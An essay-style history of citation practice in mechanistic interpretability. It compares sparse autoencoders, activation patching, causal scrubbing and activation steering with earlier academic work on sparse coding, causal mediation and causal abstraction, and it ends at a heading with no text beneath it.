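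Like superposition, the four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons. But it breaks down if a red triangle and a blue square appear together, since their binary numbers overlap. Elhage and colleagues made a real addition by treating the chance of items appearing together as a central variable. They reported that they had not found this in the neuroscience they had read.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues came much closer in 2016. They studied word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. A word such as "bank" has several meanings, and they proposed that its vector is a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings. They recovered the meanings by sparse coding, which is another name for dictionary learning. With $v_w$ for the vector of word $w$, the model is

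$$v_w\approx\sum_i\alpha_{w,i}\,A_i$$

where only a few of the $\alpha$s are non-zero and each $A_i$ is an "atom of discourse". Apart from the offset $b$, this is the SAE's decomposition. Arora's group also used the word "superposition".

A word vector for "bank" combines the river and money meanings in every sentence, because each word has only one vector. A language model instead computes a new activation each time the word appears, ideally with only the relevant meaning active. An SAE trained on these activations can therefore show what the model represents at a particular point in a text, which a dictionary of word vectors cannot.

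Subramanian and colleagues brought in the autoencoder in 2018 with SPINE ("sparse interpretable neural embeddings"). They too started from existing word embeddings, and they trained a sparse autoencoder to convert these into dimensions that people could interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe list SPINE among seven papers as evidence that NLP researchers have long been interested in sparse encoding. The math is again largely the same as in later work on sparse dictionaries, which differs mainly in using contextual activations.

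Yun and colleagues had already applied sparse dictionary learning to contextual activations in BERT, a widely studied language model. They found factors that separated the meanings of a word, tracked patterns within a sentence, or captured long-range dependencies. *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, a personal blog post by credwood, called their paper the most promising work in the area at a time when Anthropic's public results were still limited to toy models.

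The clearest additions of 2023 were therefore scale and causal testing. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons. The SAE isn't trained on how features affect the model's output, so they could use those effects afterwards as an independent check. If a feature seems to stand for Korean text, changing its value should change the model's predictions accordingly.

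The toy model is related to compressed sensing, an older area of mathematics about recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a short list of measurements. In the toy network, $x$ is the long list and $Wx$ is the list of measurements. Recovering $n$ values of which $k$ are non-zero takes on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ measurements, and Elhage and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on $W$, the same limit applies to their network. Ignoring a constant factor, a layer could hold about 4 features per dimension if each is active 10% of the time, and about 22 if each is active 1% of the time.

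But compressed sensing normally takes $W$ as given and decodes the measurements with a powerful algorithm. The toy network learns $W$, decodes with a single ReLU layer, and may drop unimportant features. Compressed sensing has phase changes too, between settings where recovery almost always works and settings where it almost never does. Elhage and colleagues noticed the parallel but couldn't explain it.

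### What the articles cited

Citation of earlier work improved steadily from 2017 to 2023. Olah's 2017 and 2020 articles both appeared in Distill, so the sequence was not strictly self-published at this stage. The 2020 article mentioned research on disentanglement, the closest established field, but cited none of it.

The September 2022 arXiv version of *Toy Models of Superposition* is much better. Its related-work section discusses Yoshua Bengio's work on disentanglement, compares the toy model with compressed sensing point by point, and calls the search for feature directions "a relatively standard" sparse coding problem. But its history of superposition omits Arora and names only two origins: the hypothesis from Olah's own circuits research, and a paper by Cheung and colleagues on storing several whole models in one set of weights.

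The article on Anthropic's site now gives a different history. It calls Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that its authors know of, and says that Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding. It adds a comparison with attempts to make word embeddings interpretable through sparsity, a description that fits SPINE. In the acknowledgements, Elhage and colleagues thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing them to related work they had "originally missed". Bricken was later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

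The introduction probably changed as well. *Notes from the original paper*, posted by the reader akashrma on a personal site, lists the works on superposition in the order Arora, Goh, Olah's 2020 article, another Anthropic article, a paper on compressed sensing, Thorpe and Bengio. The 2022 version seems to number its references in order of appearance, and Olah's 2020 article is number 1 and Bengio's paper is number 5. These numbers match the order in the notes exactly if Arora and Goh are removed, which suggests that Thorpe and the compressed sensing paper were in the introduction from the start and that Arora and Goh were added later.

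This is a good correction, and more than most conference papers get. But the passage on the history of superposition isn't marked as revised, so a reader who looks only at the website will think it always cited Arora. Someone who complained about the omission in late 2022 would now look careless. The arXiv copy makes it possible to check whether the citation was missing.

The omission is harder to excuse than a missed preprint would be, because Arora's paper appeared in 2018 in the ACL's journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It uses the word "superposition" for much the same idea, and a reviewer who worked on word meaning would quite likely have known it.

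By 2023, Bricken and colleagues explicitly credited earlier work. They wrote that their decomposition was "not new" and that the problem of finding it was "mathematically identical" to dictionary learning. They also acknowledged substantial earlier work applying dictionary learning to network activations, Conjecture's report, and a parallel SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

A forum reader asked the Cunningham team why their paper seemed to have no related-work section and mostly cited other safety groups. A team member replied that they had searched for ways to decompose activations and found little beyond Yun's paper. That is plausible for activations, since SPINE and Arora's work dealt with word vectors, but those papers are close enough that an NLP reviewer would probably have asked the team to cite them.

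### Casper's argument about entanglement

Stephen Casper, a co-author of a large survey of interpretability methods, made the most detailed complaint in 2023. He argued that polysemanticity and superposition were new names for entanglement, which Bengio and colleagues had described in 2012. A network's representation is entangled if its individual neurons mix the separate factors that explain the data, such as an object's shape and the lighting. By 2020, researchers had published a substantial literature on how to disentangle representations. In Casper's view, the new vocabulary had split researchers into two groups who worked on the same problem without learning from each other, and he said it had confused him too.

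Casper made the same criticism of Anthropic's article on its softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. Neural networks had used such competition, known as lateral inhibition, since at least AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and he thought the article gave too little credit to such work. But he conceded that Olah's group seemed to have known the entanglement literature, and that the 2022 article on toy models treated related work much more thoroughly than the earlier articles had.

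Casper is right about polysemanticity, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is much the same thing as a neuron in an entangled representation. But he is wrong to include superposition, because a representation can be entangled without it. For example, two neurons could encode two features, $a$ and $b$, as $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled. Yet there are only as many features as dimensions, and a rotation recovers both features perfectly. No rotation can do this for the triangle, because its three features can't all be perpendicular in a plane.

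Bricken and colleagues found another reason to distinguish superposition from polysemanticity. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example of four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next word. If a single on-off neuron responds only to the first feature, the average loss is about 0.8. If it responds to the first two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. At least for language models, this counts against the hope, common in disentanglement research, of building a network whose neurons each have one clear meaning from the start.

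### Had anyone done the same experiments?

A commenter replied to Casper that researchers often work on one idea under several names, and doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made Anthropic's points with similar experiments. Casper didn't name one, and answered that he objected more to the confusion and duplicated work than to the missing citations.

The reply holds up well for the toy model. Elhage and colleagues built on Saxe and colleagues' mathematical analysis of networks without activation functions, in which superposition never helps. None of the precedents Casper raised involves training a small network with known features and mapping when it begins to superpose them. Elhage and colleagues said they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration, and it is reasonable to accept that until somebody finds one.

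The reply is weaker on the hypothesis itself. Arora's paper is not about entanglement, so it doesn't strictly contradict the commenter's sentence, but it had already proposed that vectors contain many sparse components in superposition, and had recovered them from real data. Yun's paper is also a precedent for the general experiment in the SAE work that followed later in 2023. A fair version of the reply would be that nobody had explained when superposition should arise, or tested a dictionary of this size by intervening on the model. That is a narrower contribution than the Thread alone suggests, but still a respectable one.

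### Two complaints on Twitter

Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint two other complaints from 2023. Shauli Ravfogel, an NLP researcher who had worked on removing information from a model's representations to see whether the model uses it, wrote that many of the claims in one post, apart from "the autoencoder bit", had appeared before. He suspected that the autoencoder was unnecessary for many of the findings. He said the post ignored much of the previous work, and that this was "not atypical".

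The tweet as reprinted doesn't name the post. It mentions an autoencoder, which fits *Towards Monosemanticity* but also Cunningham's paper and Conjecture's report. If Ravfogel meant *Towards Monosemanticity*, he was too harsh about the method, which Bricken and colleagues described as old. He may still have had a point about the findings, since one can credit the inventors of dictionary learning and overlook the people who had already found similar features by simpler means.

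The anonymous user @typedfemale criticized Anthropic, though no particular article, for not grounding its interpretability research better in compressed sensing and frames. The user thought academics who had spent years on these subjects would be more useful to the company than LessWrong posters. A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space and may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. The triangle in this section's first example is a standard frame called the Mercedes-Benz frame.

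The complaint is partly unfair with regard to compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues devoted a section and a proof to the subject, and they thank Piotr Indyk, a co-author of the theorem they used, for discussing the results with them. But a comment on their article shows that the advice was sound. They had reported, as an empirical observation, that the shares $D_i$ tend to add up to the number of dimensions when the arrows are packed efficiently. In the triangle, for instance, three shares of ⅔ add up to 2. Fred Zhang, a PhD student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, pointed out that when the arrows are evenly spread, $D_i$ nearly equals the leverage score, a familiar quantity in numerical linear algebra. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is the number of dimensions.

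## Activation patching and causal scrubbing

When a sparse autoencoder finds a direction that correlates with Korean text, researchers still have to show that the model uses it. The usual test is to change an activation and see how the output changes. When the new value comes from the same place in another run of the model, MI researchers call this activation patching. Academic researchers had been using the same method on neural networks since 2020 under other names. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a more ambitious test from activation patching without citing that academic work.

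### How patching works

A good language model continues "When John and Mary sat down to breakfast, John passed the milk to" with "Mary". Change the second "John" to "Mary", and the right answer becomes "John". Suppose a researcher wants to know which components carry the information about who is passing the milk. The researcher measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so that a positive score means "Mary" and a negative score means "John". The experiment takes three runs (the scores here are invented):

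1. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, known as the clean one, and saves its activations. The score is 4.
2. The researcher runs the model on the changed prompt, known as the corrupted one. The score is −2.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one attention head with the activation saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from the altered value. The score is 1.

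Corrupting the prompt lowered the score by 6 and patching the head raised it by 3, so the head restores half of the effect:

$$\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=\frac{3}{6}=\frac12$$

The researcher then repeats the third run for every other component of interest, or uses gradients to estimate the results more cheaply.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Both prompts mention milk, so a head that only tracks the milk has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching that head has almost no effect, even if the model's output depends heavily on it.

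The scores also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose two heads both carry the name of the person passing the milk, and the later layers need only one of them. Patching either head restores the whole effect, so their scores add up to 200%. If a researcher instead copies corrupted activations into the clean run, both heads score zero, because when one is broken the other still works.

### Earlier names for the same step

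Causal mediation analysis is a method from statistics for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied it to gender bias in language models, treating parts of the network as the mediators.

Mediation analysis requires the third run above. To measure the direct effect, the analyst changes the input but holds the mediator at its original value, here by running the corrupted prompt with the head's clean activation. The score falls from 4 to 1, so the direct effect is −3, out of a total effect of −6. To measure the indirect effect, the analyst keeps the original prompt and gives the head its activation from the corrupted one. Both interventions are activation patching. A mediation analyst and an MI researcher may report different comparisons between the runs, but they intervene on the network in the same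 way.

Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford also replaced an activation with its value on another input, which they called an interchange intervention, but they compared the result with the prediction of a simple algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular layer. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the layer should hold 9. If the researcher copies that layer's activation into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output should become 9 + 3 = 12. If the layer holds only the first number, the output will instead be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

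A patching score would show in either case that the layer affects the output, but the researcher can discover that the proposed algorithm is wrong only by comparing the output with the predicted 12. Geiger's group repeated the comparison for many pairs of inputs and reported how often the network's answer matched the algorithm's, a measure they called interchange intervention accuracy.

According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group used an early version of this analysis in 2020 to explain how transformers handle negation when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021 and 2022 the group developed the theory and applied it to harder language examples and computer vision. Li, Nye and Andreas also used the method in 2021 to look for representations of meaning in language models. A small academic literature therefore existed by the time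 mechanistic interpretability researchers took up patching.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT-2 stores facts, also restores activations from a clean run, but it corrupts the other run with random noise instead of changing a word. Changing a word removes one known piece of information and points the model towards another answer, while noise removes information less selectively and may push activations to values that the model doesn't normally produce.

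Giulianelli and colleagues intervened on a language model even earlier, in 2018, but this was not patching, because they did not copy the new hidden states from another run.

### The glossary's attribution

In 2022 Neel Nanda published a reference work for the MI community, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

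This slip matters more than it would in an ordinary blog post because Nanda wanted the glossary to be a "canonical source" and suggested that newcomers read it from the top for an overview of the field. Someone who learned the subject that way would think patching began in 2022.

Nanda's mistake was not self-serving, since he credited a paper he placed outside MI. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that placement odd, because he counted the technique as MI but not the paper he thought it came from, which used the technique to decide where to edit a model. They take this as evidence that "mechanistic" had come to describe a group of people rather than a method. By Nanda's own classification, though, MI had borrowed patching from outsiders, and his only error was which outsiders he credited.

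### How causal scrubbing works

Patching a head can show that it matters for a task, but it is not enough to test a complete account of how a network does the task, which gives each of several components a role. MI researchers had generally tested such accounts with ad hoc ablations, which remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which eight authors published on the Alignment Forum in 2022, proposed a standard procedure that would give any sufficiently precise account a single score.

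In a simplified version of Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers and answers "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and nothing else matters.

The researcher starts with the input (5, 6, 7). If A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, its activation on any other input with that property should work just as well, so the researcher replaces it with A's activation on (8, 0, 4). For B, the researcher can use (1, 9, 2), because its second number is also greater than 3. Every other component can get its activation from a random input. The network should still output "true", although no component's activation comes from the original input. If A actually responds to the third number, replacing the 7 with a 4 may change the output.

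The full algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making the same kind of replacement at each earlier step. One run can therefore combine a lot of inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood Research's experiments. After many runs, the researcher compares the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's.

Redwood calls each replacement a resampling ablation and prefers it to setting activations to zero or to their average. If a component's output is always close to 10, for example, it carries almost no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that value. Setting the output to zero can break the network and make the component look important. Replacing it with the component's output on another input does no harm, because that value is also close to 10.

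### What Redwood found

The team first scrubbed a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance against randomly shuffled answers. They had an outline of which three heads mattered and a more detailed account of how those heads worked. The outline recovered 88% of the performance when combined with one part of the detailed account, 84% with the other part, and 72% with both. The drop is unsurprising because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, which gives the network more chances to fail.

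The other experiment concerned induction heads in a two-layer model. The simple account of how the two heads work together recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction was likely to help. Redwood raised this to 86% with several changes, such as letting the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. The result suggests that the popular description of induction heads left out much of the mechanism.

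The meaning of a score of 35% or 86% is less clear. Some months later, a co-author wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. An account with a middling score might be mostly right but missing a few details, or it might be too incomplete to be useful for safety.

A wrong explanation can also pass the test. The team acknowledged that if two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. Another early commenter, evidently Nanda because he mentions the glossary he was writing, worried instead that the test might be too strict a standard for calling something a circuit.

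Buck Shlegeris, another author, later called the work a solid contribution, valuable mainly for its negative results. Partly because of those results, the team gave up interpretability within a few months, and he wished they had never started on it. He thought others had done little with causal scrubbing, partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes people's explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. A commenter replied with several examples of people using it on small models, including one where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up quite well.

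### How far it resembles causal abstraction

Geiger's group had been developing a theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. For a neural network, the simple model is the proposed algorithm, and interchange interventions test whether it fits. Redwood also starts with a simple diagram, maps its parts to parts of the network, and then replaces activations with ones from other inputs. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) treats Redwood's resampling ablation and Geiger's interchange intervention as the same operation.

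The methods differ in which replacements they allow. In the adding network, Geiger's group would replace a layer that holds 3 with one that holds 9, and check that the answer changes from 6 to 12. Redwood would only take replacements from inputs whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (2, 1, 8), and check that the answer stays at 6.

Causal scrubbing therefore never checks the answer a hypothesis predicts. Suppose someone correctly identifies what A and B do in Redwood's example, but thinks the network answers "true" when exactly one of the two numbers is greater than 3. This hypothesis permits the same replacements as the correct one, so it gets the same score. Geiger's comparison catches the mistake on (5, 6, 7), where the network answers "true" and the proposed algorithm answers "false".

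Causal scrubbing is more demanding in other ways. If a component feeds both a later component and the output, an ordinary interchange intervention on it changes what both receive. Redwood's algorithm treats each path separately, so the later component and the output can receive activations from different inputs in the same run. It also makes all replacements at once, whereas the earlier Stanford experiments apparently made one at a time. Shlegeris considered making them all at once the core of the contribution, because he saw no other way to score a whole explanation with one number. Interchange intervention accuracy was already such a number, though it came from less demanding tests.

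Redwood compares average performance before and after scrubbing, so an improvement on one input can cancel out a decline on another, while Geiger's group compares answers input by input. Jenner and colleagues conclude that probably neither method is just a stricter version of the other, since each can accept hypotheses the other rejects.

Redwood's algorithm was new, but it addressed much the same question as the Stanford group's work and was built around a step that group had published two years earlier. A peer reviewer could reasonably have accepted the algorithm as a contribution, but would have wanted a comparison with the Stanford work.

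### The forgotten citation

One commenter on Redwood's post called the algorithm very similar to recent work from the Stanford AI Lab, and was told that it was "pretty different", though it tried to solve a related problem. Another commenter, evidently Jenner, was working on a third method of the same kind. He went through the differences and at first considered them matters of implementation. When someone pointed out that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed most of them, he replied that the remaining one, the choice of interventions, was bigger than it had seemed.

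The missing citation came up again in 2023, in the comments on Stephen Casper's post about safety researchers who reinvent academic work. Casper had called causal scrubbing exciting without mentioning related academic work. A reader asked whether it was another case of rediscovery, given the work of Geiger, Icard and Potts. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work before writing the post and thought it "importantly different". They had forgotten to cite it and hoped to correct the omission in a forthcoming arXiv paper.

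Redwood's team say they knew the work and left it out, whereas the Anthropic team had missed Arora's paper on superposition. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a long draft of the causal scrubbing work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, has the same omission as the final post. Its related-work section discusses Meng and colleagues but not Geiger's or Vig's groups.

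That section makes the gap more serious than an incomplete reference list. Chan and colleagues object that causal tracing uses random noise instead of activations from other inputs. They say noise takes the model outside its normal range and may have no effect if the activations are much larger. These are good objections, and the published post repeats them. But Geiger's group had been using activations from other inputs since 2020. A reader who knows only the comparison with Meng will probably credit Redwood with an improvement that was already in the literature.

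Redwood's acknowledgements thank eight named people, including Nanda and Casper, and many others for feedback. Despite this informal review, the post was published without citing the Stanford work. Either nobody brought it up or the authors didn't act on the suggestion. The reply that the methods are importantly different, even if correct, belongs in a related-work section.

### What happened to the correction

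The promised arXiv paper does not seem to have appeared. According to Shlegeris, the team stopped working on interpretability a few months after the post, so it may not have had much interest in turning the post into a paper. In September 2025 the body of the post still didn't cite Geiger or Vig, and its suggested citation was still to the Alignment Forum. The missing citations are hard to excuse, since adding a sentence and a link to a forum post would have taken a few minutes.

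Another post on the forum did correct the record. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, also co-wrote the June 2023 comparison with Jenner. It dates the Stanford group's work to 2020 and explains both methods in detail. It describes the two lines of work as developing "mostly independently", which is compatible with Redwood's team having known Geiger's papers before writing their own post. Readers can find the comparison through the comments on the original post, but those who stop at the end of the post won't learn it exists.

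Geiger's group has since incorporated causal scrubbing into its own theory. An early version of its main theoretical paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), presented several methods as special cases of causal abstraction, including causal mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations. Causal scrubbing was not among them, but the group had submitted the paper in January 2023, very soon after Redwood's post. The final version, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025), was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. It mentions causal scrubbing in the abstract and has a section on it.

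They put that section under ablation, alongside concept erasure and sub-circuit analysis, and put activation patching and causal mediation under interchange interventions. Placing the section under ablation agrees with Redwood's description of causal scrubbing as a generalized form of ablation, but Jenner and colleagues explain causal scrubbing through interchange interventions. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Redwood ablates a component by replacing its activation with one from another input.

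Geiger and colleagues are not neutral judges of who came first, and their theory also covers sparse autoencoders, steering, and LIME, a method for explaining a model's outputs without looking inside it. If causal scrubbing fits into a framework that broad, we can infer little about how original it was. However, they did read a forum post that hadn't cited them and work out how it related to their own research. Redwood's team had meant to do the same with Geiger and colleagues' work.

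## Two forum disputes over activation steering

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change what the model writes. Safety researchers developed a simple version of the method on the forums in 2023, and it led to two public disputes about citation. Both are easy to follow because the authors and their critics argued in the comments and recorded many of the changes they made.

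Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was a leading critic in both disputes. He has also helped to organise machine-learning conferences, so neither dispute was simply between academics and safety researchers. In the second, he was defending his own paper, which an academic had already criticised for ignoring earlier work.

### How a steering vector works

In May 2023 Alex Turner, an independent researcher, and several co-authors posted experiments on GPT-2-XL, a fairly small language model. The model completed the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After activation steering, it completed the same prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

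The method takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the word "Love" and save the activation that enters layer 6, a list of 1,600 numbers.
2. Do the same with the word "Hate".
3. Subtract the second list from the first and multiply the result by a chosen strength, here 5. This is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the steering vector to the activation at the first word, "I", and let the later layers carry on from there.

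Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, the paper that grew out of the post, use the rule

$$h'=h+c\,(h_+-h_-)$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts, $c$ is the strength, and $h$ is the activation that the researcher wants to change.

The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation had only two numbers, one for affection and one for being a capitalised word. "Love" might give (3, 8) and "Hate" (−1, 8). Their difference is (4, 0), and multiplying by 5 gives (20, 0). Adding this to an activation of (2, 5) produces (22, 5), which greatly increases the affection number and leaves the capitalisation number unchanged. Attention heads in later layers can then carry the change from "I" to the words that follow.

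Turner's group also found that a "wedding" vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting others. For the paper, they tried a wedding vector at each layer. At the best layer, over 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. They acknowledged in the post that they had picked the best of three outputs for many examples, and that they had tried for an hour to find a vector that made the model speak French, without success.

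Readers quickly used these details to run their own experiments. One made a smaller version of GPT-2 write something that looked like French by adding up 56 steering vectors built from half-translated sentences. Another questioned the claim that a pair of prompts works better than one. In a blind test on themselves, they judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, and found no difference in coherence. A conference reviewer might have asked for this comparison but probably wouldn't have run it. Turner's group had no experiment ready to cite in reply to the reader.

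### The request for a fuller related work section

The post was very well received on the forum. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen", though he later ranked another technique above it. Hendrycks asked whether posts like this could have more thorough related work sections, since an empirical paper usually discusses ten or more earlier works. He had spent many minutes looking for a mention of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 preprint by Ilharco and colleagues, and found one sentence about it in a footnote.

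Hendrycks made the request partly because he mistook a break in the middle of the related work section for its end, and so thought the section discussed only two papers. Oliver Habryka, a forum moderator, counted about ten and told him so. Turner counted 14, including some in footnotes.

Turner's group moved the footnotes into the text, removed the confusing break, added subheadings and wrote a paragraph on task arithmetic. Hendrycks still wanted to know how much of the idea was new. He also asked what Kwa's praise showed about the community's ability to notice progress that wasn't posted on its own forum, if Ilharco's group had already had a similar idea.

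Another critic had complained that LessWrong posts often have unclear or missing sections on earlier work, and Turner told them he had written his with that complaint in mind. The critic acknowledged that the post was far more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and cited most of the relevant kinds of research, but objected to its framing. Turner's group had called activation additions a new way of interacting with language models, whereas the critic thought the group had adapted "well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. A reader who knew only the forum could easily miss this, and the critic suspected that Kwa had.

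### How close the earlier methods were

Ilharco and colleagues also subtract one thing from another and add the difference to a model, but they do it with weights. They take a model with weights $\theta$, train it further on some task to get $\theta_{\text{task}}$, and compute

$$\theta'=\theta+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{task}}-\theta)$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the new model better at the task, and a negative one makes it worse, which is useful if the task is something like writing toxic text. One can also add the differences for several tasks to the same model.

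The formula for task arithmetic looks much like Turner's, and the two methods can coincide. Suppose part of a layer computes $Wx+b$, where $x$ is its input and $W$ and $b$ are weights. Adding a steering vector $v$ to the output gives $Wx+(b+v)$, which is the same as changing $b$ to $b+v$. Turner and colleagues describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms" for this reason. Task arithmetic normally changes $W$ as well, so its effect on the layer depends on the input. Turner's method adds the vector only at certain words of the prompt, which no permanent change to $b$ would reproduce.

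In practice, the methods differ more in how much computation they need. Turner's method needs two very short runs of the model, and the user can switch the vector off for the next prompt. Task arithmetic needs a full round of extra training for each task. One commenter considered Turner's method orders of magnitude more efficient. Hendrycks asked whether it worked less well, and the commenter agreed that a reviewer could sensibly request a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxicity.

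Turner was unsure whether activation additions or task vectors would matter more for alignment. He thought activation additions might be able to switch a model's priorities on and off, or might only change its style superficially, in which case task vectors were probably more important.

The closest precedent was a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, who steered a language model by adding vectors to its activations. They found each vector by gradient descent, adjusting it until the otherwise unchanged model produced a particular sentence almost word for word. They also used such vectors to change the style of a text. Turner's method adds vectors in the same way, but Subramani's takes longer to find them and has to start a new search for each one.

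In a summary of earlier work, Turner's group acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to activations, but claimed to be the first to do so without "machine optimization" such as gradient descent. Turner said he had found and cited two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that added such vectors. The group's claim to be first was modest, and nobody in the thread produced a paper that contradicted it.

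The critic who objected to the framing also discounted the use of a simple average, arguing that it is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". This can be exactly right for a linear probe. If the probe starts from zero and trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with the usual logistic loss, its first step points along the difference between the two groups' averages. The argument is weaker against Subramani's method, which takes many steps and passes each one through the rest of the network.

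Even without it, the idea of adding and subtracting meanings was old. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace both task vectors and steering vectors to word embeddings, which researchers had used since 2013 to solve analogies by vector arithmetic. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues altered a language model's hidden states to improve its predictions, though they used a probe's gradient to decide how to change them. Turner's group made the operation much simpler and found that it still worked on a general-purpose language model. The result was useful and partly surprising, but Kwa's praise makes more sense if one doesn't know the earlier work.

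### From the post to the fifth version

A reader at DeepMind said a reading group there had discussed the work and wondered why it wasn't on arXiv. A preprint followed in August 2023, titled *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Its subtitle refers to the lack of optimization that had set the method apart from Subramani's.

The claim to be first had become broader but less certain. Gavin Leech, a co-author, had joined the project after the post. The abstract on his website ends by calling *Activation Addition* the "first?" alignment method that needs neither training data nor gradient descent. The forum announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, uses "unusual" instead. The doubt was justified, because careful prompting doesn't need training data or gradient descent either, and Turner's group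 had themselves described prompting as a kind of activation addition in the original post.

By the fifth arXiv version, which includes tests on a 2024 model, Turner and colleagues had dropped the subtitle and the claim to be first. They now say they "unify past literature" to introduce activation engineering. In the abstract, they credit Subramani's group with the term "steering vector". In the related work section, they name a 2020 system by Dathathri and colleagues as an early antecedent and say that Li and colleagues had independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful. A table there sorts earlier methods by how researchers find the vector and whether they apply it to weights or activations. This is close to what Hendrycks and the other critic had asked for.

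The related work section discusses Ilharco's paper, which started the argument, less than the corrected post does. It lists the paper among methods that alter weights and includes it in one cell of the table, but omits the post's paragraph contrasting it with activation additions. It also doesn't mention Giulianelli's experiment.

Turner and colleagues also did not compare their method directly with task arithmetic. They tested whether it reduces toxicity, using 1,000 prompts and several rival methods. On OPT, an openly released model, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text somewhat less fluent. They say they left out methods based on further training because they wanted to consider ones that need less compute. That is a fair way to limit a study, but it leaves Hendrycks's question about performance unanswered. Outside groups have since compared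 various steering methods with one another.

The group had told the DeepMind reader that they were preparing a conference paper. Leech's page links to a submission to the ICLR conference but still lists the work as a preprint. Judging by that page, the work had not passed peer review, though its citations improved over several versions. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the forum thread and how much from ICLR's reviewers.

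### Belinkov's complaint about Representation Engineering

In October 2023 Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues posted a long paper on what they called representation engineering. They looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then used those directions to read what the model represents and to control what it does. In the main text, they compared their control method with Turner's.

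Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed it on Twitter as important work but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Counting back from 2023, that period begins in 2018, the year of Giulianelli's experiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines, the simpler methods that a new one should be compared with. The tweet, as they reprint it, doesn't list any papers.

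Zou's team couldn't reply to Belinkov that their work was only a draft, as a forum author could have, because it was a full paper on arXiv. Only five months earlier, Hendrycks had explained on the forum that a good related work section shows busy readers how much of the work is new. He was right, even though his own paper fell short of this norm. Its omission suggests that knowing the norm isn't enough, since authors can only contrast a method with work they have read or think relevant. Zou's team evidently knew Turner's work, which had started on a forum a few months before, but according to Belinkov they overlooked years of papers from NLP conferences.

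The point about baselines also came up on the forums. After Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, wrote about the paper, a reader replied with *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, which argued that an ordinary linear probe would probably read a model's representations about as well as the new method. The one comparison the reader found in the paper supported this, though they were unsure exactly what Zou's team had compared and didn't think a single experiment settled much. Another reader asked why the main text compared the control method only with Turner's and not with others, such as Li's. A reply, evidently from a member of Zou's team, explained that probes read representations but don't control anything, so the comparison with probes was in other sections. This answered part of the question but didn't explain why the main text left out Li's method.

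### The refusal post

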